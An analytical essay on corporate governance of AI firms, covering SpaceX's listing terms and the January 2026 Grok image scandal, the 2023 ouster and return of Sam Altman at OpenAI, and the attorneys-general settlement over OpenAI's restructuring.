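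SpaceX bans class actions and jury trials wherever a case is heard. Suppose SpaceX hid a serious fault in Grok, and 100,000 small investors lost $2,000 each when the truth came out. Their combined loss of $200 million would be enough to interest a good lawyer in a class action. But suing individually over $2,000 would make little sense, so the ban would protect the company from most of those claims.

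### The argument over the rules

On 13 May, a week before the prospectus became public, three people who oversee large American public pension funds sent Musk a letter of objection based on press reports (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). Mark Levine and Thomas DiNapoli are the comptrollers, or chief financial officers, of New York City and New York State. Marcie Frost runs CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Together their funds manage more than $1 trillion.

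They asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to end the extra votes within seven years. They argued that Musk should not be able to block his own removal, that someone else should chair the board, and that most directors should be independent. They also wanted SpaceX to drop mandatory arbitration and the 3% threshold for lawsuits. Any large deal between SpaceX and Musk's other companies, they said, should need approval from independent directors and from a majority of the shareholders unconnected to Musk, checks that were absent when SpaceX bought xAI.

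According to the letter, the investors who wrote it will soon have to own SpaceX even if they dislike these terms. Much of their money tracks the whole American stock market, so they must buy the shares once SpaceX joins the main indexes. This is a strong reason to doubt that the market will punish bad rules, since many investors will have to buy whatever the rules are.

The letter is less convincing when it suggests that only Musk could ever meet the 3% threshold for a derivative suit. Shareholders may combine their holdings, and BlackRock owns about 6% of Meta, so a very large fund manager could eventually own 3% of SpaceX, though it might not want to sue.

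Levine told Bloomberg (2026) that Musk did not reply. The prospectus that SpaceX filed on 20 May contained the provisions the funds had opposed. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, wrote to SpaceX on 9 June. On 10 June Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked the SEC to delay the sale. The shares began trading on 12 June.

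The pension funds wrote to protect their beneficiaries' money, and their letter doesn't mention Grok. AI safety campaigners would also have benefited if Musk had agreed to the funds' requests.

Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, argue in *Top IPO, Weak Governance* that Musk could in theory keep control with far less than his present stake. If the other Class B holders sold their shares, which would convert those shares to Class A, he could keep a majority of the votes with about 9.1% of the company, or one-eleventh, the threshold for any founder with ten-vote shares.

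They also explain why Musk might choose rules that make SpaceX less valuable. Suppose the rules bring him $100 million in private benefits, such as favourable deals with his other companies, but cost shareholders as a whole $200 million. With 40% of the stock, Musk bears $80 million of the loss and comes out $20 million ahead, while everyone else loses $120 million. Selling down to 9.1% would leave him with the same control but less reason to prevent a scandal. If Grok's behaviour cut SpaceX's value by $1 billion, he would lose about $400 million with his current stake but only $91 million with the smaller one.

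In a second article, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, addressed investors who think Musk is a genius. Such investors may want him to set the strategy, but that is no reason to let him decide how to divide the proceeds. He is 54 and may be a worse leader at 84, and the prospectus does not name the people who would control his shares after his death. Nothing obliges him to spend any particular amount of time on SpaceX either, although the company has promised not to remove him. (Bebchuk was an expert in the Delaware case over Musk's Tesla pay, as the professors disclose.)

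Musk defended the rules in a post on X on 15 May, quoted by Teslarati (2026), writing that he needed to keep SpaceX "focused on making life multiplanetary" and not on someone's quarterly bonus. Nishant and Saini, reporting for Reuters, found that many investors accept weak governance because of his record. Another investor argued in Fortune (2026) that funds which insist on a separate chairman stand to lose by avoiding the company. Some investors, including the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension, did avoid it because of its governance, but Bloomberg reported that buyers had ordered more shares than SpaceX was selling.

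Musk's argument is a reasonable defence of voting control, because a Mars colony won't produce quarterly profits and shareholders with enough votes might well cancel it. It is a poor defence of the other rules, such as the ban on class actions, which has no obvious connection to reaching Mars.

### The Grok images of January 2026

By early January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children without their consent, often with requests as simple as "remove her clothes". AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 images made with Grok. According to DW, more than half showed people in "minimal attire", mostly women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be minors.

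xAI was still a private company, and its investors took no visible part in what followed. The pressure came from governments and politicians:

| Date | Pressure | Change by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January | |
| 9 January | Democratic senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
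| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia soon follows | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | That night, xAI restricts the editing of images of real people |
| 16 January | California sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation into X | |
| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation | |
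| February | Ireland's privacy regulator opens an inquiry | |

X made its first change on the day Ofcom's deadline expired, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The concession probably reduced the number of images, but it also meant that anyone who wanted to make an image undressing a stranger on X now had to pay the company.

The larger change followed five days later, when xAI stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account on X to edit pictures of real people into bikinis and similar clothing, according to Profit's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced his investigation earlier that day, but xAI had probably begun work on some of its promised fixes before then. AFP's *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualized AI images* (2026) reported that European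 officials were already assessing those fixes. By then, two countries had also blocked Grok, and Ofcom could seek fines or restrictions on X in a third.

The wording of X's new policy on Grok suggests that the company worried more about the law than about public disgust. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that Grok would stop generating images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal". A company worried mainly about public disgust would have had little reason to keep allowing the images wherever they were legal.

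California's cease-and-desist letter, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 16 January, can't have caused a change made two days earlier. The European investigations listed in Intelligibberish's *Grok's Deepfake Reckoning* (2026) also came after the change and can't have caused it either, although xAI may well have expected them.

The role of the app stores is harder to judge. Apple and Google could have made Grok much harder to get on most of the world's phones, and private pressure from either might have made xAI act faster than any regulator could. SpaceX later told investors that losing its place in the stores would be a serious risk. Advertisers may also have complained, and Musk may have wanted to settle the matter before the merger with SpaceX, which was less than three weeks away. The public record doesn't show how much each of these motives mattered, but it does show that legal threats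 preceded both changes.

Musk appears to have conceded roughly what the law required and kept the rest of what critics disliked. In June, SpaceX was still describing a "Spicy" mode as a feature of Grok's image generator.

Meta removed the worst passages from its chatbot rules while a reporter was still asking about them, but xAI made its main change only after two countries had blocked Grok. Voting control can't explain the difference, because both companies' founders had it. Musk's rules at SpaceX wouldn't have helped him against those blocks, since they bind only shareholders.

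### What the listing added

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks and can be liable for misleading buyers. SpaceX therefore had to publish information about Grok that xAI, as a private company, could have kept to itself. SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried a heightened risk of producing misinformation, abusive content and explicit images of people without their consent. It also disclosed that regulators and police in several countries were investigating, that people had filed lawsuits seeking class-action status, and that it had already lost access to some markets.

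Critics can quote these warnings against SpaceX, but the warnings also help the company. A shareholder who loses money over Grok will find it harder to claim that SpaceX hid the danger, because the prospectus disclosed it.

On 16 June, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's IPO filing didn't mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the February merger, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had sold the shares four days earlier, so the complaint came too late to deter buyers in the offering. It could still lead to an SEC investigation.

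On 19 May, the day before SpaceX made its prospectus public, two former OpenAI employees and a group of AI safety nonprofits published a letter to potential investors. They argued that xAI's poor safety record created "unpriced risks", according to a WIRED report that the campaign group Encode reposted. The timing was sensible because SpaceX still needed $75 billion from these investors, who could refuse to buy. After the sale, they could only sell their shares to one another, which might lower the share price but would take no money back from the company.

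The letter had no visible effect on the sale. Investors may have judged the risk to be small compared with the value of the rockets and satellites, which is plausible for a company worth about $1.8 trillion. A fine that would have crippled xAI on its own might barely show in SpaceX's accounts. The merger may therefore have made Grok's safety less important to investors just as the listing gave them more information about it.

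Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court days before the listing, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026), he had complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety as it developed Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) adds that he was dismissed in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give to xAI's leaders. These are only Kim's allegations, and he sued nine months after leaving.

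If Kim is right, xAI's leaders missed a warning about Grok a few months before the image scandal. SpaceX's listing made his complaint relevant to prospective shareholders, though he could have sued without it. SpaceX's 3% threshold doesn't apply to him because he is suing as a former employee, not on the company's behalf. If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers can request xAI's internal messages about Grok's safety, which small SpaceX shareholders are unlikely to see.

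## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's founders once refused Musk the kind of control he now has at SpaceX. They set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, with Musk as its main early donor. In 2017 they discussed adding a company that could raise money from investors, and Musk wanted to control it. In an email that September, his associate Shivon Zilis wrote that co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were "holding firm" against giving anyone control. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's coverage of the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, describes the email.

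The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so it never decided who was right about Altman's dismissal. But much of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from the case, because most of the people involved testified under oath.

### A board that answered to no investor

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

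The nonprofit's board governed both the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary. Most of the directors were independent and held no equity, according to OpenAI (2023). Startup investors normally insist on board seats and use them to influence the hiring and firing of executives, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

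The directors chose new directors and could remove one another. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chairman of the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Any four of the six could dismiss Altman without investors' approval. On paper, he was easier to remove than the leader of any of the other three companies.

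The board had held the power to dismiss Altman for years without using it. Several researchers unsuccessfully asked the board to push him out before they left to start Anthropic, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says this was not feasible until most directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors had left, and the rest could not agree on replacements. If two more of Altman's friends had been on the board, the four directors who dismissed him would have had only half the votes.

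### Toner's paper and the fight over her seat

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner co-wrote. It is mostly about governments and "costly signals", which are promises or actions that others can believe because backing out would hurt whoever made them. One case study applies the idea to companies that release chatbots. It praises Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released something similar, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had apparently encouraged. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper also links the excitement over ChatGPT to a possible "race to the bottom" on safety.

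The passage worried Altman because it came from a director while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and the agency might take it as a sign of deeper problems. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email quoted by Futurism. OpenAI could probably have ignored the same passage from an outside academic.

Altman then tried to have Toner removed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). People familiar with the conversations said he misrepresented directors' views to one another. He allegedly told some of them that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed. OpenAI said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. But Bloomberg also reported that during the talks about his return he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors'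 views, which would concede at least part of the complaint.

The paper didn't split the board neatly into a cautious side and a commercial side. Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point supported removing Toner. Brockman testified that he also supported her removal, according to WIRED's *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'*, though he gave no reason. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted her out at the same time, they were one vote short of removing her. Within weeks, Sutskever joined Toner in voting to dismiss Altman.

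If Altman had replaced her with an ally, his opponents would have had three votes out of six and could not have dismissed him.

Toner later said that matters came to a head after the paper (Fortune, 2024), but the directors had other grievances. She testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman had told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, although he said he didn't benefit from it.

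The paper was therefore not the main reason for the dismissal. It contributed mostly by provoking Altman to try to remove Toner, which the directors saw as fresh evidence that he was manipulating them.

### Five days in November

In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that Altman would have found a way to make their discussions disappear if he had known about them.

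On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They told Altman the next day, a Friday. He testified that he replied that this was "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto, 2026). The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company the same day. Most employees and investors had no warning.

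OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that allowing this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner disagreed with the second point. Her argument makes some sense, because a charity meant to benefit humanity need not keep its company alive if the company has become harmful. But it was unlikely to persuade people whose work and savings depended on OpenAI.

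That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders run OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. He didn't know who had made the first approach. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By Sunday night Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. On Monday, 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI lab. In a letter to the board, OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them and said Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one.

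Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of 700 employees, or about 96%, signed the letter that day. Field gives a later total of more than 750. That is about 97% of the roughly 770 employees Bloomberg reported. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

The employees who signed the letter demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and resign, and they suggested two new directors, including Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, with Taylor as chairman of a new board. The other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Employees had no right to elect directors, but one of their two candidates now chaired the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

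### Why the board couldn't make its decision last

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but not the power to make the dismissal last. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a majority on Monday, even after Sutskever changed his mind. They could have refused to take Altman back, but they might soon have been governing a company with almost no employees.

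The board reversed its decision mostly because it risked losing the staff. OpenAI's value depended heavily on people who knew how to build its models, and they could leave at any time. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way".

Many employees had a financial reason to feel strongly. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty, anger at the board or a wish not to stand out, and nobody knows how many signed mainly for the money. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his own stake, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026. The outside directors held no equity and would lose no money if the sale fell through.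 This kept personal gain out of their judgement, but it may have made it harder for them to predict how the staff would react.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable. An employee who resigns in protest usually risks months without pay, but OpenAI's staff could expect to keep working with the same colleagues and boss. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI. In text messages in Field, however, Altman wrote to Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement for the board "doesn't work". Microsoft was apparently helping to negotiate who would sit on the board, although it was an investor without a vote.

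With a large endowment, the nonprofit could have paid for computing without Microsoft, but money alone wouldn't have kept the staff. If the employees had backed the board, Microsoft would have had few people to hire. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft mattered in the five days between Altman's dismissal and his return mainly because Microsoft could offer the employees jobs.

The board also needed a successor whom the staff would accept, and Murati might have been one. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and employees knew her well. But Toner testified that Murati didn't want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that, by telling employees about her own complaints. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how others reacted and didn't realize that her own position would influence them.

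Murati blamed the directors for a process nobody could trust, and said OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both women may have been right. The easiest way for the directors to improve their chances was probably to secure Murati's public support before dismissing Altman. Shear, whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy", was a much weaker candidate because the staff did not know him.

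It is unclear how much a fuller public explanation would have helped. The directors said only that Altman had not been consistently candid. They refused his offer of an apology partly because they feared that people would mistake one incident for the whole case against him. A detailed statement could also have exposed employees who had complained about Altman and were afraid of what might happen if he found out.

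The memo's evidence was also weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several second-hand claims in it, including one about why Altman had left his previous job. He knew of no director who had spoken to the witnesses he suggested. If the board had published the memo on Friday, Altman could have spent the weekend attacking its weakest claims. But staying silent also hurt the board, because employees who were inclined to trust it had very little to defend.

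Unlike Zuckerberg, Altman had no controlling vote, but he got his job back because the staff were willing to leave with him. Critics who wanted to remove him in 2023 therefore had to persuade many of his employees as well as four directors.

### Safety, trust or incompetence

In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished a review of the dismissal, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary published by OpenAI, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority and that their public statement was accurate, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without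 being obliged to, so this last finding does not show that the dismissal was unjustified.

Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so the review was not entirely detached from the outcome. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. But OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors as Investigation into His Ouster* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence. Zilis, who had served on OpenAI's board until earlier in 2023, testified that this lack of openness was her greatest concern in the affair, though her ties to Musk give her a reason to be critical.

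The 2026 testimony gives more support than the summary does to the view that safety was at stake. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Sutskever testified that he feared Altman's behaviour was bad for developing AI safely. During the weekend of the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any mental task). However, she also testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

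The safety and trust explanations largely overlap, because a board needs to trust the chief executive to oversee safety. Part-time directors can't test a model themselves, so they rely on him to tell them which checks it has passed. If they believe he misleads them about those checks, they can't oversee safety properly, even if no product has yet hurt anyone. The board said something similar that Sunday, when it argued that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Altman denied this at the trial, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and attributing the dispute partly to "misunderstandings".

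There is a strong case that the directors acted incompetently, whatever their motives. WilmerHale found that they had acted hurriedly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had some reason to please OpenAI, since he still owned part of it and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, but he was also criticising a decision he had helped make.

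The directors had a reason for secrecy, because Altman had recently tried to remove one of them and might have tried again if he had had more warning. But the secrecy kept them from preparing the staff, Microsoft or a successor. An experienced board might have suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated, which would have given it time to test Sutskever's claims. Altman's supporters could still have revolted, but they would have found it harder to argue that the board had already made up its mind.

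After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and added three directors who had held senior posts at large organisations. The hotline might have helped the old board, because employees had been afraid to bring complaints about Altman to the directors, but neither change would have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

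## Charity law and the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff overturned a decision of its nonprofit board by threatening to leave. A year later OpenAI's leaders proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The people best placed to stop them were two elected officials, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. They had power over the plan because a charity controlled the company, even though neither owned shares in OpenAI or sat on its board.

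### What an attorney general can do about a charity

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, even if its directors would prefer to use them for something else. OpenAI's articles of incorporation describe its assets as "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", a phrase that one of Bonta's deputies quoted to the company in December 2024, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. If the directors transferred the business to investors for less than it was worth, they would be giving away property they held for the public.

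The attorneys general enforce this duty for the public. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings, the state's attorney general, represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". Only voters in Delaware, which has about a million people, can vote her out. California's charity law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the company had to satisfy both states' attorneys general.

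No official can make Meta or SpaceX serve a mission, because neither company holds its assets for a charitable purpose. Attorneys general have other powers over such companies, as New Mexico's case against Meta and California's letter to xAI showed. A subpoena that the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) sent to OpenAI in August 2026 relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer law that Alabama could also use against a company with no charitable mission. But consumer laws cover how a company treats its customers, and don't let an official ask whether the right people control it.

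### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a PBC, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI needed more money than it had imagined, and investors wanted ordinary shares instead of the capped returns it had offered since 2019.

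The nonprofit would have become a very rich minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because they can supervise only how a charity uses the powers it has.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AI policy work, warned of "red flags" within a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company an excuse to become a normal business. Meta also urged Bonta to block the plan, according to a Reuters report in The News International. As a competitor, Meta had an obvious interest in slowing OpenAI down.

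Both attorneys general were already investigating. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan got out. In December Bonta's office asked OpenAI for details of the restructuring and the value of its assets, and wanted an answer by 8 January, according to The Markup (2025).

### What the critics asked for

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to intervene. Its main demand, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, was that OpenAI transfer the full market value of its nonprofit assets to independent charities. Fred Blackwell, who runs the foundation, conceded that being a nonprofit "may no longer suit OpenAI", but said it could not abandon its obligations. He put the assets at over $300 billion, close to the reported value of the whole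 company.

Two weeks later more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, published the first Not For Private Gain letter. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among them. The signatories cared mostly about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge. They also warned that the plan would remove the two officials' power to protect the public.

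These demands were in tension, because a nonprofit should get a high price for giving up control but has much less to sell if it keeps it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, went further than either group of critics and wanted the nonprofit dissolved, since it was already "little more than a rubber stamp" for the company.

OpenAI told Goldman that its new company would resemble Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The organisers replied that none of the letter's former OpenAI employees worked at Anthropic. OpenAI was also courting California's nonprofits, and on 15 April it named the advisers to a new commission on its charitable work, among them Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union. The commission could advise on how the nonprofit should help communities, but its role did not settle whether the nonprofit would control anything.

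OpenAI's deadline gave Bonta and Jennings a further advantage. Goldman reports that the company had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to get all of a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. Even a weak lawsuit that an attorney general eventually lost could have lasted past December.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. The commercial arm would still become a PBC and investors would get ordinary shares, but the nonprofit would choose the company's directors. Bret Taylor, the chairman, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and "engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025).

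Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's April petition in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" and wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That complaint was unfair, because the December plan was still OpenAI's published position when the coalition wrote its petition. The lawyers themselves wrote that the board had decided "this month" to keep the nonprofit in control.

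They also tried to link the petition to Musk, whom they accused of "harassment and misinformation", and said that the coalition's legal positions echoed those of competitors who would profit from OpenAI's downfall. The coalition's members were mostly California charities and unions, which don't compete with OpenAI.

The lawyers made better arguments about the law. They wrote that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial stakes in the company, and that nobody had diverted these to private use. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, where a nonprofit owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. They also argued that Musk's February 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets was irrelevant to their value because the nonprofit would now keep control. OpenAI could therefore use the nonprofit's continued control as a reason to pay it less.

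The lawyers mentioned disagreements about the scope of Bonta's powers as attorney general and about whether California or Delaware law applied, but chose not to argue them while the talks were going well. The dispute ended in a settlement, so no court decided these questions.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office and OpenAI made their agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced hers the next day. The text from the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and Jennings's list of commitments are similar on the main points:

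| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Only the Foundation's board appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The committee stays under the Foundation and can halt a model's release |
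| Separate directors | The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more Foundation director must serve only the Foundation |
| Notice | The Foundation warns the attorneys general before major changes to the company's governance |

The Foundation's right to choose directors comes from a special class of shares, OpenAI's Class N stock. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, the company also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or, in most cases, issue other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up the stock.

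Other shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the Foundation held 26% of the shares in October 2025, removing a director it supported would have taken about 90% of the remaining votes (two-thirds divided by 74%). That threshold falls whenever OpenAI issues more shares and the Foundation doesn't buy its portion. By 2026 the Foundation's stake was about 22.5%, which lowers the threshold to about 86%.

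The rule on safety decisions differs greatly from ordinary PBC law. Suppose OpenAI's directors are deciding whether to delay a model for two months of extra testing, at a cost of $3 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not do so when the decision is about safety or security. In May the company's lawyers were still telling Bonta that directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests, so the attorneys general apparently won this point over the summer.

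The SSC can require safety measures even when a model is within OpenAI's own limits on risk. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. But the committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain assessed the agreements in November 2025.

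California must get at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state. The notice period begins only when the notice is complete, and Bonta can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto these changes, but three weeks is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, which PBC law alone would not require.

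Jennings's office was especially pleased that OpenAI's charter would guide the new company. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

### How much the critics had to do with it

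The attorneys general and OpenAI describe their talks differently. Jennings's office wrote that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Bonta said he had "secured concessions" and would therefore "not be in court opposing" the restructuring (quoted in SFist, 2025). OpenAI described the talks as dialogue. The attorneys general want to impress voters, and OpenAI wants to present the change as its own considered decision, so neither description is enough to establish how hard the officials pushed.

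The attorneys general probably forced a change that OpenAI's leaders would not have made on their own. OpenAI's own announcements are better evidence of this. In December it published the structure it wanted, and in May it accepted a different one, even though it still had the same reasons for wanting the first. Bonta could have sued, and he evidently wanted people to know it.

The evidence that the letters of April 2025 caused the reversal is weaker. The reversal came 12 days after the Not For Private Gain letter, but both investigations were months old by then. OpenAI also had other reasons to reconsider. According to a Financial Times report cited by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was already considering in February whether to give the nonprofit special voting rights, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. On 1 May, a federal judge had allowed part of Musk's lawsuit over the restructuring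 to continue.

The critics may have had more influence on the details. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, a week after the reversal, and the October terms addressed many of the concerns in that letter. Jennings had hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, so she could have arrived at similar terms without the critics' help. But a small team of state lawyers negotiating with one of the world's most valuable companies was surely glad to have former OpenAI employees explain which powers mattered.

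The outcome was much closer to what the former employees wanted than to what the California coalition wanted. The nonprofit stayed in charge, and no independent charity received the value of its assets.

### What the nonprofit lost

Until 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole business, and the mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision that the rule may not cover. When deciding whether to campaign against a safety law, OpenAI's directors may be free to consider how much the law would cost the company.

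The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Microsoft's rights extend to AGI under the new terms.

The financial loss is harder to judge. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received all the profit above the investors' caps, along with a small direct stake. The restructuring replaced this with 26% of the company. A simplified comparison ignores the small stake and any later share sales. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take *C* in total, and OpenAI eventually makes a total profit of *P*. The nonprofit would get *P* − *C* under the old structure, or nothing if *P* is less than *C*, and 0.26*P* under the new one. The old structure is better for the nonprofit if *P* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

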